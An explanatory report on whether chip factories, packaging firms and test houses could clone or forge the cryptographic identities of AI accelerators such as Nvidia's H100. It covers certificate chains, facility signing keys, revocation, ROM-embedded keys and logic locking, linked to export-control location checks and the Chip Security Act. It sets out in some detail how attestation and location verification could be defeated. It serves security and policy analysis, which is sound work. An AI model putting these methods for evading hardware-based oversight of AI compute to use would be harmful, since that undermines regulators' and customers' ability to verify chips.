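# Could chip factories, packaging houses and test sites clone or forge the identities of AI chips?

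## What is a chip identity, and who handles an AI chip before it is sold?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that training and running AI models require. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known examples. Recent accelerators each hold a secret number, the device key, which the chip uses to prove over a network that it is a particular, genuine unit from a particular vendor. The key and the vendor's signed statement about it make up the chip's identity. This identity has to be installed during manufacture, when companies other than the vendor hold the chip most of the time. A foundry prints the design onto silicon, packaging and test firms turn the silicon into a finished part, and board and server makers build the part into a computer. Whether any of these companies could copy or fake an identity depends on what they hold and when.

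### How a chip proves what it is

An imaginary accelerator, the K1, has a key pair made up of a secret number x, which is its device key, and a public key X that anyone may see. In the elliptic-curve systems that many chips use, X = xG, where G is a publicly known point on a curve and xG means x copies of G added together. Computing X from x takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has a practical way to recover x from X if x is a random number of 256 bits or more.

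A signature lets the K1 prove that it holds x without revealing it. In the Schnorr scheme, one of the simplest, the chip signs a message m by picking a fresh random number k, computing R = kG, and hashing R and m together into a number e. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes.) The signature consists of R and s = k + ex, with the arithmetic wrapping round at a fixed large number. Anyone who has X can check whether sG = R + eX. A signature made with x always passes, because sG = kG + exG = R + eX. Without x, finding an s that passes is as infeasible as working out x from X.

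So far the K1 has shown only that it holds the secret belonging to X. The evidence that X belongs to an accelerator is the device certificate, a short statement signed by the vendor that "public key X belongs to a genuine K1, serial number 4711". The vendor signs it with a secret of its own, called a signing key. Vendors usually keep their most important signing key, the root, locked away and use it only to sign certificates for intermediate signing keys, which then sign the device certificates. These signatures form a certificate chain from the root through an intermediate key to the K1, and anyone who has the root's public key can check every link. Nvidia's GPUs have such a chain, with several links.

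In attestation, a verifier, such as a customer's computer or a regulator's server, sends the K1 a random number it has never used before. The K1 already has a hash of its firmware, which its root of trust (the small protected part that holds the device key and checks the first code to run) took at startup before letting the firmware run. The K1 puts the random number and the hash into a report, signs the report with x, and sends it back with its certificates. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the root, checks the signature against X, compares the hash with a list of approved firmware, and checks that the random number is the one it sent, so that a recording of an older answer won't pass.

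If every check passes, the verifier knows that whoever replied could use x and that the vendor's signing key once certified X. The verifier can only infer that a K1 replied, by assuming that x exists nowhere except inside one properly built K1. How reliable that assumption is depends on what happened to the chip in the factories.

Some systems use a list in place of a certificate like the K1's. *ZTEE*, an essay on hardware supply chains by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, describes an attestation service that holds a database of public keys and chip data from the factory, and issues a certificate when a report matches an entry. The ability to add entries to that database is as useful to a forger as a signing key.

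### Where the device key comes from

The K1 can get its x in two basic ways. In key injection, a machine outside the chip generates the number and writes it in. Flashbots gives a secret in Intel's SGX, a security feature of Intel processors, as an example, and rejects the method outright for its own purposes because whoever generates the key can keep a copy. In the other method, a random number generator on the chip turns electrical noise into x. The designers can wire the storage so that only this generator can write to it. Then x never leaves the chip, and the chip sends out a certificate request, which carries X to whoever signs certificates.

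Either way, the chip has to keep x while the power is off, usually in a bank of eFuses, which are one-time programmable bits that a pulse of current changes permanently. The eFuses also hold serial numbers and settings, including the lifecycle state, which determines which test and debug functions the chip allows. Blown fuses are fairly large by the standards of a modern chip, so they are hard to protect from someone with a good microscope.

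A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny variations between one piece of silicon and the next. These variations arise when the foundry makes the chip, and the circuit derives a secret from them instead of storing one in the ordinary sense. The readings are slightly noisy, so error-correcting logic converts them into the same number each time. The case for PUFs rests on three claims that must be checked for each design: that no factory can make two alike, that opening the chip to read its structure destroys the secret, and that the variations contain enough randomness.

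The vendor keeps its signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that uses the keys to sign on request without revealing them. An HSM in a factory can keep a technician from stealing the signing key. It can't verify by itself that a public key it signs came from a real K1, so the rules about who may send it requests matter as much as the HSM itself.

Flashbots favours combining a random number generator with a physical unclonable function (PUF), and points out that if the key is created only when the operator receives the chip, nobody earlier in the supply chain has seen it. But someone must still decide whether the new key came from a genuine chip, and a remote vendor can only do that by relying on a secret or record created at the factory.

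### From design file to server

The K1's designers start by writing code that describes how data moves between registers (RTL, for register transfer level). Specialised software turns this code into a netlist of gates and wires, then into the GDS file, a giant layered image of the chip. The foundry supplies the building blocks for this last stage. The vendor also licenses blocks such as the memory controller from other firms, so the K1 contains circuits that the vendor did not design.

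The foundry receives the GDS file, makes the masks that carry the pattern for each layer, and prints wafers with dozens of K1 dies on each. It therefore has every die and the whole geometry of the chip, including the root of trust. Unless the K1 gets its secret from a PUF, the foundry does not have a device key at this point, because x doesn't exist yet.

The next step is wafer sort, which finds the dies that work. Fine needles touch the contacts of each die, and a tester runs a program the designers supplied. Either the foundry or a test house may do this. This is the first time an outside machine exchanges signals with the K1, and the chip is at its most accessible because the tester needs access to internal circuits that the vendor will later shut off. The tester can also blow fuses, for example to record a serial number or disable a faulty core.

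A packaging firm then gets the wafers, a map of the good dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory from a memory maker, and the assembly drawings. It cuts out the dies and mounts each beside its memory on a common base. Before mounting, it has loose dies and loose memory in the same building and decides which to pair. The finished package goes to final test, where a test house (often the same company) runs it at full power and grades it by speed. The test house may also finish the provisioning by creating x, collecting the certificate request, loading the certificate, and setting the lifecycle state that closes the test functions.

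The board maker receives finished chips, a board layout, and the firmware to load into a memory chip that sits beside the K1. It solders the chips to the board, sometimes along with a separate root-of-trust chip. The server maker gets the boards, adds processors, networking and more firmware, tests the machine and ships it. By then the identity is normally in place, and these two firms control the hardware and firmware around it.

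Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip between key generation and delivery. Sometimes one company has several roles. Intel, for example, designs and manufactures the processors that carry SGX and also runs the attestation service. AI accelerator vendors mostly don't own foundries, and they have published little about which station creates the key and who is present there. In other kinds of chip, provisioning happens at wafer sort, at final test or as late as board assembly, so the route described above is typical but may be wrong for any given accelerator.

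### Four dishonest results

The simplest goal for a dishonest person along this route is a clone, which is a second device or a program that holds the K1's x. A program is enough because a verifier across a network receives only numbers. The clone and the original share a serial number, so a verifier might notice if both contact it at the same time from places far apart.

A forger generates a new key pair instead of copying the K1's secret. They then get the new pair certified with the vendor's signing key as belonging to a genuine chip, either by stealing the signing key or by slipping a false certificate request in among the real ones. A forged identity has no duplicate that could expose it, but the vendor's production record might, if the vendor has a reliable one and somebody checks the identity against it.

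A less obvious attack is to make keys predictable. Suppose a flaw in the K1's random number generator means that x is always one of 2⁴⁰ values (about a trillion) instead of one of 2²⁵⁶. Anyone who knows of the flaw can use a well-equipped machine to compute xG for each value until one matches the X in the chip's certificate. The attacker can then clone every chip with the flaw, without further access to the factory.

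The last possibility leaves the cryptography intact. The key is secret and the certificate is valid, but the hardware around them differs from what the vendor designed. It might have extra logic that leaks data, a disabled defence, or a die from somewhere else. Inspection has some chance of finding such changes because they are physical, as Flashbots observe, whereas copying a key need not leave any mark on the chip.

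### What depends on these identities

Smuggling has made chip identity a political matter. US export controls bar the most advanced AI chips from China, and regulators want to know where a chip is after it is sold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

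One way to check the chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the K1 a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the sender at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges a centralised system of such pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, to be the most robust and feasible option. It also says the system has "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. The method assumes that the answer came from the chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting the private key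 the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that rent out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, uses the tool's records in its audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

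A more distant use is checking that countries keep an agreement about AI. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to track chips because secret data centres are hard to find and the supply chain for chips is narrow. A data centre would then record what its chips did and show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds mechanisms that would report how much computing a training run used or which accelerators took part, and licences that a chip would need to operate. Each of these uses requires someone to trust a message because of the chip that signed it.

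Confidential computing is already sold commercially. A hospital, for instance, might encrypt patient records so that only the K1 it rents can decrypt them, and the cloud company that owns the machine can't read them. Before sending anything, the hospital's software requests an attestation.

| Use | Cloned identity | Forged identity | Predictable keys | Genuine identity, altered hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
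| Location check | A copy replies from the permitted site while the chip runs elsewhere | Little help if the regulator asks for a particular serial number; works if it merely counts valid replies | As cloning, for whole batches | Works if the part that holds the key can stay behind and reply alone |
| AI agreement | A program signs false accounts in a real chip's name | Invented chips stand in for ones the owner has moved | As cloning, for whole batches | The chip signs false readings of its own work |
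| Confidential computing | A program poses as the chip and reads the data | The same | The same | The chip passes its checks and leaks the data |

Some of these uses take much more cheating to defeat than others. A smuggler who wants to hide ten thousand chips from a location check needs ten thousand clones, each with the right serial number. A cloud company that wants to read a customer's data needs only one false identity that the customer's software will accept, and can reuse it. Signatures also can't protect an agreement against chips that never got an identity. Such chips can still compute, and no list of identities will show that they are missing. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest monitoring fabrication plants as one place to start counting chips.

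### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering since 2025 whether to make location checks compulsory. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Amendment text of 29 August from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have the Commerce Secretary require, within a year of enactment, each covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, lists possible methods: on-site audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies that keep control of the chips, pings to a trusted server, and other mechanisms at the Secretary's discretion. Of the named methods, only the ping has to rely on device keys; an auditor, for example, can count the chips in person.

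The industry has objected throughout. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and the lobby group TechNet called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in a joint letter and asked for a technical feasibility review before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

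Nvidia told a lawmaker something different in private, by his account. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, spoke to MIT Technology Review in November 2026, in an interview that *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises. He said that the Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions never put anything in writing, but that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The magazine said this went further than anything the company had made public. That may be too strong, because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.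 Foster's account is one side's memory of a conversation. Even if it is accurate, it concerns whether a chip can report its location, not whether that report could be trusted if an opponent had a copy of the key.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it on 26 March, a week after a Super Micro co-founder was indicted over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) cited several sources who expected to see it in an amendment to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions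 in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A month later, Newsroom America still listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate text.

Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. If the check relied on device keys, a forged identity could allow an unlicensed chip to run, as well as mislead a regulator.

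## Who can sign a valid identity for an AI accelerator today?

Anyone who can use the signing key of the "Provisioner CA" can sign a valid identity for an Nvidia H100. (A CA, or certificate authority, issues certificates.) Nvidia's technical documents don't give the key's location and only outline the rest of the system, so outsiders have had to work much of it out. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) ran an H100 in confidential computing mode, intercepted the functions in Nvidia's driver and attestation software that fetch certificates, and extracted the whole certificate chain.

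### The five certificates of an H100

The chain has five certificates, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists any other number as an error.

| Certificate | Key it certifies | Key that signs it | Where a verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's top signing key | The same key | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | A signing key for one GPU model, to judge by the name | Root key | The driver |
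| Provisioner | The signing key that certifies individual GPUs | Model key | The driver |
| Device identity | One GPU's device key | Provisioner key | The GPU |
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU's own device key | The GPU |

The device identity certificate serves the same purpose as the K1's device certificate. The K1 has no equivalent of the attestation certificate, which the H100 needs because it signs reports with a separate attestation key rather than its device key. At startup, the H100 derives the attestation key pair from a secret held in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, then uses the device key to sign a certificate for the new public key. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key.

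A verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplies, because a tampered driver could supply an entirely false chain, including the root. It checks the signatures from the device identity certificate upward and queries an Nvidia server to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. If these checks pass, it requests the attestation report, which can hold 64 measurements, and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware.

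Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation. They found signs in the driver's code that Nvidia moved some early security functions to a different on-chip processor in the next generation, Blackwell, so details of the H100's chain may not apply to Blackwell chips.

### One chip's key and the provisioner's key

A thief who copies the attestation key of a single H100 can use it to sign believable reports only about the firmware from which the GPU derived the key. Nvidia's verification service has an error code for a report whose firmware identifier doesn't match the one in the certificate. The stolen key becomes useless once verifiers stop accepting the firmware version it was derived from.

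The device key is more useful to a thief, who can use it to create a new attestation key, sign a certificate for it, and name any approved firmware. This fully clones only that one GPU, and each further identity requires another theft.

Anyone with the provisioner's signing key can forge a GPU identity without having a GPU. They pick a random secret y, compute Y = yG, and sign a statement that Y belongs to a genuine H100. The signature passes the verifier's test because it was made with the provisioner's key, and nothing in the calculation depends on whether y is stored in a chip. The forger can repeat this as often as they like with new serial numbers, and can use each fake identity to certify an attestation key, as a real GPU would.

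Getting the HSM to sign a false certificate request would work as well as stealing the provisioner's key. The root and model keys are more powerful, since either would let a forger set up a new provisioner, but they are needed so rarely that Nvidia can lock them away. Nvidia must use the provisioner's key once for every GPU it sells, so the production line must be able to reach it, either directly, over a network, or through batches of requests that somebody carries to it.

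The revocation check might expose some forgeries. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the status server reports a certificate as good, revoked or unknown. If the server works from a list of every certificate that Nvidia has issued, an invented certificate should come back as "unknown", which Nvidia's verification service treats as an error. If the server only has a list of revoked certificates, the invented one may come back as "good". The documentation doesn't specify which kind of list the server uses. Even with a complete list, a false certificate with the same number as a real one would get the real one's status, because a request identifies a certificate by its issuer and number and leaves out the public key. However, somebody could notice that two certificates had the same number but different keys.

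### What Nvidia has left open about its GPUs

How exposed the H100 is to a dishonest factory depends mostly on where the provisioner's key is kept and whether the GPU generates its own device key or a machine injects it. Nvidia's published technical material doesn't establish either point.

Nvidia's white paper on confidential computing, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes the identity as based on a "key fused onto the GPU", but leaves out who generates the key, who writes it, and at which site. An earlier version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025) adds that the device key is unique and that Nvidia burns it into fuses "during silicon manufacturing". These details come from Nvidia's patents, which are weak evidence about the product because companies write patents to cover many possible designs. The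 patents and a conference talk also differ on which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report.

"Burned into fuses" is also compatible with both methods, since the number in the fuses can come from a generator on the chip or from an outside tester. The phrase suggests that the key exists before the GPU reaches a board maker, which would put the sensitive moment at wafer sort or final test, but "silicon manufacturing" is too vague to rely on.

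Nvidia makes a stronger claim about some neighbouring parts, the switches in its GB200 racks. Its *Switch System Attestation View* says that the identity keys there "are only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves". If this is true from the moment each key is created, it rules out injection by a machine that keeps copies, but the statement may describe only the finished product. The list of attesting parts contains security chips for the switch's processor, firmware and management controller, but no GPU.

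The most likely place to find out whether an outside firm operates the provisioner is a certificate policy, in which a certificate issuer sets out who may request certificates, how it protects its signing keys, and who audits it. Nvidia runs its certificates through Nvidia Device Identity Services, a public-key infrastructure for its devices, whose home page has an entry for certificate policies. If the policy is vague, a customer can ask Nvidia.

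The driver supplies the provisioner certificate, so each driver release has to include every provisioner certificate that its GPUs need. Counting these certificates would show roughly how many provisioner keys exist, but not where they are held, because a certificate contains the public key and doesn't record where the private key is kept.

### Facility keys in Nvidia's switch trays

Nvidia has documented a signing key tied to factories, but for a different product, the switch tray, which is the part of a rack that holds the chips connecting its GPUs to one another. The tray contains a TPM (trusted platform module), a standard security chip found in many computers, and uses it to attest to the software the tray started. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes the certificate chain for the key inside this TPM. A common Nvidia root certifies an intermediate key that Nvidia keeps at its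 headquarters. That key certifies a "Provisioning facility ICA" (intermediate certificate authority), which certifies the individual trays. Nvidia writes that "multiple instances" of this facility key "exist for each manufacturing facility".

That wording could mean one key per facility or several. Nvidia doesn't say where these keys are kept, though it does for the key above them. The natural reading is that they are in the factories, but a key named after a factory could also be in an HSM somewhere else that the factory reaches over a network. A dishonest employee would find it much harder to steal a key kept that way, but might still be able to send the HSM false requests.

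The tray's TPM has a second key, the endorsement key, which the TPM's manufacturer certifies. The H100's chain has no such safeguard. If a verifier required both keys, a forger would need a genuine TPM for every false tray, as well as the use of a facility key. TPMs are not hard to buy, so this requirement would mainly stop forgers from inventing trays entirely in software.

Nvidia seems to have kept the pattern for newer racks. Its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* offers downloads for the switch trays of VR NVL systems: one root certificate, one second-level certificate, and four third-level certificates numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. Nvidia doesn't match these to facilities. The gaps in the numbering may mean other keys exist or Nvidia reserved numbers it hasn't used.

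Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card also has three certificates above the device's own. Those three come with the card's firmware image, while the device's own certificate is loaded into write-protected memory during manufacturing, according to Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. So a factory at least loads the device certificate, and may or may not sign it. Customers can add their own certificate chains in other slots on the card. A cloud company could use these to recognise cards it has already inspected, but its signature adds no evidence about what happened in the factory. But Nvidia supports only certificates under its own root for the separate security chips on its boards, according to its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

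Like the switch tray, the H100 has three certificates above the device's own, and its provisioner certificate is where the tray has its facility certificate. It is a reasonable guess that Nvidia organises the two in similar ways. However, trays are assembled products, whereas a GPU apparently gets its key while it is still a die or a newly packaged chip, so different companies may be involved. Nvidia could have put a facility key in every test house, or it could have kept all GPU signing at headquarters, as some designs do to prevent a factory from certifying anything on its own.

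### Other vendors

None of this can be assumed to apply to accelerators from AMD, Google or Huawei, because each vendor chooses its own arrangement. A buyer has to ask each one where the signing key is and where the device key comes from.

Contributors from AMD, Google, Broadcom and Nvidia worked on a specification for device identities from the Open Compute Project, a group in which companies share data-centre hardware designs. The specification calls whoever issues the device identity certificates the "PKI owner" and defines this as an entity with its own root key. That entity doesn't have to be the chip's vendor. It could also be a cloud company, and a device might then have one identity that goes back to its maker and another that goes back to its owner. A regulator can't rely on the identity certified by the owner if that owner might want to deceive it.

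Intel makes its own SGX processors, so the secret it injects into them passes through fewer outside companies than a secret that a vendor without a foundry injects at a contractor's site.

Intel also sells a service, Intel Trust Authority, that verifies Nvidia GPUs and can do so with a local verifier. The local verifier still gets the reference measurements and the revocation status of certificates from Nvidia. Customers therefore get an independent check of the calculations, but Nvidia remains the only authority on whether a certificate should exist.

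### Revoking a facility's key

Nvidia already runs a system for revoking chip identities. Nvidia's *Releases* dates the status service for H100 device certificates to July 2023 and its extension to NVSwitch certificates to August 2024. The server signs each response about a certificate's status and gives it an expiry time. In Nvidia's published example, a response is valid for one day, so a verifier that stores responses might keep accepting a revoked certificate for up to a day.

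To revoke a facility's key, Nvidia would mark that facility's intermediate certificate as revoked, without having to revoke each certificate below it. Because a verifier checks every certificate in the chain, it would then reject every identity ever signed with that key, including those of genuine devices as well as forgeries.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a test house provisions 2,000 accelerators a day with one signing key, and after 200 days the vendor learns that someone has used it to sign 500 false certificates. Revoking the key would invalidate those 500, but also the certificates of 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 genuine chips, or 800 for each forgery. At an assumed $30,000 apiece, those chips cost $12 billion. If the vendor had changed the key every week and could show that the forger had used only one week's key, revoking it would affect only 14,000 genuine chips.

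A stranded chip still works as a processor, but its owner could no longer rent it to customers who need the confidential mode that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, in which programs may run on the GPU only after a successful attestation. A location check that relied on attestation would also fail. Under a licensing law like the one Foster plans, the chip might have to stay switched off.

It would be cheaper to spare the chips that the test house certified before the theft, but the vendor can't identify them by the dates on their certificates, because a forger with the key can backdate new ones. The vendor needs a separate record of the legitimate chips' public keys that the forger couldn't edit. It can then use a new intermediate key to sign new certificates for the 400,000 existing device keys, without changing the secrets in the chips.

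The vendor then has to get the new certificates to the chips. An H100 supplies its own device identity certificate, and Nvidia's public guidance doesn't describe a way to replace it in the field. The troubleshooting guide recommends that a user whose certificate chain includes a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and "obtain a replacement". That is reasonable for one bad GPU but impractical for 400,000. A vendor could instead publish the new certificates on a server and change the verifier software to look there, but every customer and regulator would have to update that software.

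A milder option is to suspend the certificate while investigators look into the problem. Unlike an ordinary revocation, this hold can be lifted later. The results from Nvidia's attestation software include the reason for a revocation, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* provides for a warning when a certificate is on hold. The protection a hold gives depends on how the verifier responds. A bank might refuse every chip from the suspended facility, while a cloud customer in the middle of a long training run might read the warning and continue.

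## What can a foundry learn or copy from the chip design?

A foundry needs a chip's whole design to print the chip, so it can recover any secret the designers built in, but not one that doesn't exist yet, such as the K1's device key x. Some published provisioning schemes combine a secret in the design with data that reaches the chip later, so a dishonest foundry gets part of what it needs from the masks and has to find the rest elsewhere.

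### What the layout reveals

According to the computing magazine ACM Queue, a third party may convert the GDS file into masks for the foundry, and it then has the same drawing as the foundry. El Massad, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) that a foundry can work backwards from the layout to the netlist, and from the netlist to what the circuit computes.

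A key in the boot ROM, the read-only memory that holds the first code a chip runs, is typically stored as a pattern of present and absent connections. Anyone who finds the ROM in the layout and works out how the chip addresses it can copy the key. Designers can also write a key into the RTL as a constant, which the design software implements by tying some wires to a fixed voltage or merging the constant into nearby gates. The key is then tedious to find among billions of transistors, but it is still encoded in the masks.

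One set of masks prints every wafer, so every K1 contains the same built-in constants. Changing a constant means changing a mask, which is far too expensive to do for each chip. A foundry therefore only needs to find a built-in secret once, and the vendor can't replace that secret in chips it has already sold.

The masks don't contain x, because the foundry prints every eFuse unblown, and they don't show the variations that a PUF relies on.

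Designers can avoid part of the problem by building a public key into the chip. Patent Forecast, a patent database, summarises a Tesla application that takes this approach. Tesla encrypts the provisioning data with a private key kept outside the chip, and the chip's design contains the matching public key. A foundry that found the public key could read any provisioning data it intercepted, but it couldn't produce data that the chip would accept. The application also describes an optional shared secret in the design, presumably to keep the data private, but a foundry could read that too.

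### Nvidia's patent on untrusted factories

*Secure provisioning of semiconductor chips in untrusted manufacturing factories* (Huang, Chou and Woo, 2019) describes an Nvidia scheme that depends on secrets in the boot ROM. The scheme is for companies that build Nvidia's chips into their own products and want a factory to load secrets into the chips without seeing those secrets. Nvidia puts a set of keys in the ROM before the design goes to the foundry, and later tells each customer one of these keys and its position in the set. The customer prepares an encrypted provisioning image, and the factory passes the image and the position number to the chip. The ROM then looks up the key, decrypts the image and runs it.

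The "untrusted" factory is the one that loads the image, while the foundry prints the ROM. If the foundry can read the key set, it can decrypt any customer's image, though it would first need a copy, which goes to another factory. It can probably also write images that the chip would run, since Nvidia gives the customer the same key that the chip uses. Nothing in the ROM would let it sign a certificate. All of this is inference from the patent's abstract, which deals only with the factory that provisions the chips.

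The abstract also mentions that the ROM "reconstructs" the key, which may mean that Nvidia stores the keys in scrambled form. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study of Nvidia's Tegra X2 processor, found that the ROM held some keys encrypted under another on-chip key. Such encryption hides the keys from a reader of the masks only if the other key is added to the chip after printing, for example through fuses.

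### The shared factory keys in Jetson modules

Nvidia uses a scheme much like the patent's in its Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and other machines. An earlier edition of Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes 64 keys of 256 bits each in the boot ROM, and Nvidia can assign 46 of them to customers. *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, an older Nvidia guide for its automotive chips, lists the other 18 as 16 reserved keys, one for creating further keys, and one for Nvidia's own debugging.

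The key that Nvidia sends a customer is also in the ROM of every chip of that model, and therefore in the masks. Nvidia is careful when it sends the key. The customer emails a certificate, and an Nvidia employee contacts the customer separately to compare the certificate's fingerprint. A hardware security module then encrypts the key so that only this customer can decrypt it.

At a secure site, the customer uses the key to encrypt and sign the fuse values, which include further secret keys. The factory that burns the fuses receives only the encrypted package. A foundry that had read the ROM keys could open the package, but it would first need a copy from someone at that factory.

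Opening the package would expose the customer's secrets but not necessarily give the foundry the identity of any one module, because Nvidia's procedure for burning many modules at once puts the same values into all of them. The foundry would also gain little from signing a false package, since Nvidia's software can burn an unencrypted package into a fresh module without a factory key.

The current Jetson guide describes a newer arrangement, in which Nvidia computes each customer's keys from a root key and text strings specific to that customer. The root keys are in ROM on Orin modules and in the RTL on the newer Thor modules. A customer that leaks its own key shouldn't expose anyone else's, because the calculation can't practically be reversed. But a foundry that had the root key could repeat the calculation for every customer whose strings it knew. It could probably get the strings along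 with the package, since the chip has to do the same calculation.

The Jetson and automotive guides show that Nvidia has shipped chips with shared secrets in the design, but they don't cover data-centre GPUs, so they are weak evidence about how Nvidia provisions an H100.

### Caliptra's scrambled seed

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. Its specification, *Caliptra*, comes from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware. In this specification, the fuses hold a scrambled seed u, and the design contains a "class RTL key", c. The chip combines u and c to get a secret d, from which it derives its device key. The word "class" suggests that all chips of a model share c. The CHIPS Alliance lists this scrambling as its defence against a manufacturer that tampers with the seeds.

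Suppose a test house writes a chip's seed, u, into the fuses and keeps a copy. It can't compute d, because it doesn't know c. The foundry can find c in the layout but doesn't know u. If they work together, they can compute d for every chip whose seed the test house recorded, and clone those chips. A foundry that also did the provisioning at wafer sort might have both numbers without a partner.

The specification leaves foundry integration and the work of test houses to each chip maker, so the division between foundry and test house is an inference from where the two numbers are. The specification also lists the "obfuscation key" among the secrets unique to each die, which seems to conflict with a constant in the RTL. If a vendor gave each die a different c, perhaps from a PUF, the masks wouldn't reveal it. If c is a constant, its value must be in the vendor's private copy of the design, because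 Caliptra's code is public. That public code would still help a foundry recognise the part of the layout that contains c.

The designers of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, state a similar assumption in *Device Provisioning*. They trust neither the foundry nor the test house to keep device secrets, but they assume that the two won't collude against the step in which a new chip proves that it is genuine. They also consider some mitigations in case the two do collude.

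### Extra dies

A foundry can also use the masks to print more chips than the vendor ordered. The University of Florida's *Hardware Metering* (2018), a lecture on controlling such overproduction, notes that the foundry predicts or decides the yield, the share of dies that work.

Suppose the foundry prints 60 K1 dies on each of 1,000 wafers, and 70 per cent of the 60,000 dies work. If it reports a yield of 65 per cent, it can keep 3,000 working dies that the vendor doesn't know about. This requires the foundry to do the wafer sort itself. If the vendor buys whole wafers and another company tests them, the foundry has to run extra wafers instead.

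The 3,000 extra dies have exactly the circuits that the vendor designed, so each can prove that it knows any secret in the design, and a microscope won't reveal anything wrong with it. But an extra die has no certificate for any x it generates, so the foundry would have to slip a certificate request for each one past whoever controls the signing key.

The foundry could also sell the dies without identities to a buyer who only wants to run AI models and doesn't need attestation. Someone would still have to supply high-bandwidth memory, package the dies, and build boards for them, so the foundry would usually need accomplices or a convincing cover story.

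### Why logic locking hasn't solved overproduction

Logic locking is meant to make extra dies useless. The designers add gates that let the chip compute correctly only once it holds a secret key. In the original scheme, most of these are XOR gates, which pass a signal through unchanged if their other input is 0 and flip it if that input is 1. The designers replace randomly chosen wires and inverters with XOR gates, each connected to one bit of the key. The correct bit is 0 where the gate replaced a wire and 1 where it replaced an inverter. The foundry can see the XOR gates but doesn't know the key, which the vendor loads after manufacture.

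El Massad and colleagues showed that a foundry can work out much of the key from the locked design alone. Their example is a small circuit that computes "(not A or not B) and (B or C)" and has the two-bit key 10. With the key 00, the locked circuit would compute "A and B". Ordinary design software would build that from two gates, and adding XOR gates to those two couldn't produce the circuit the foundry sees. So 00 is wrong, and similar reasoning rules out 01 and 11.

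Trying every key is impossible for a real chip. El Massad and colleagues instead started from a random key and repeatedly changed one bit, keeping the change that brought the rebuilt circuit closest to the locked one. They recovered a significant fraction of the key bits in eight large benchmark circuits, under two locking schemes. Earlier attacks had recovered keys of up to 128 bits by comparing the locked design with the behaviour of a working chip.

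They also proposed a locking method called Meerkat, with a proof that the locked design reveals nothing about the key. The proof assumes that the foundry has no working chip. This is realistic for a first production run or for military chips that never reach the market, but a foundry could buy a commercial accelerator once it was on sale. In the same year, researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi designed a chip to resist a dishonest foundry and had it made. *NYU Abu Dhabi's First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* (2017) offers all information about the chip except its secret key and invites people to attack it. It would be encouraging if the chip survived, but a university test chip is much simpler than a GPU.

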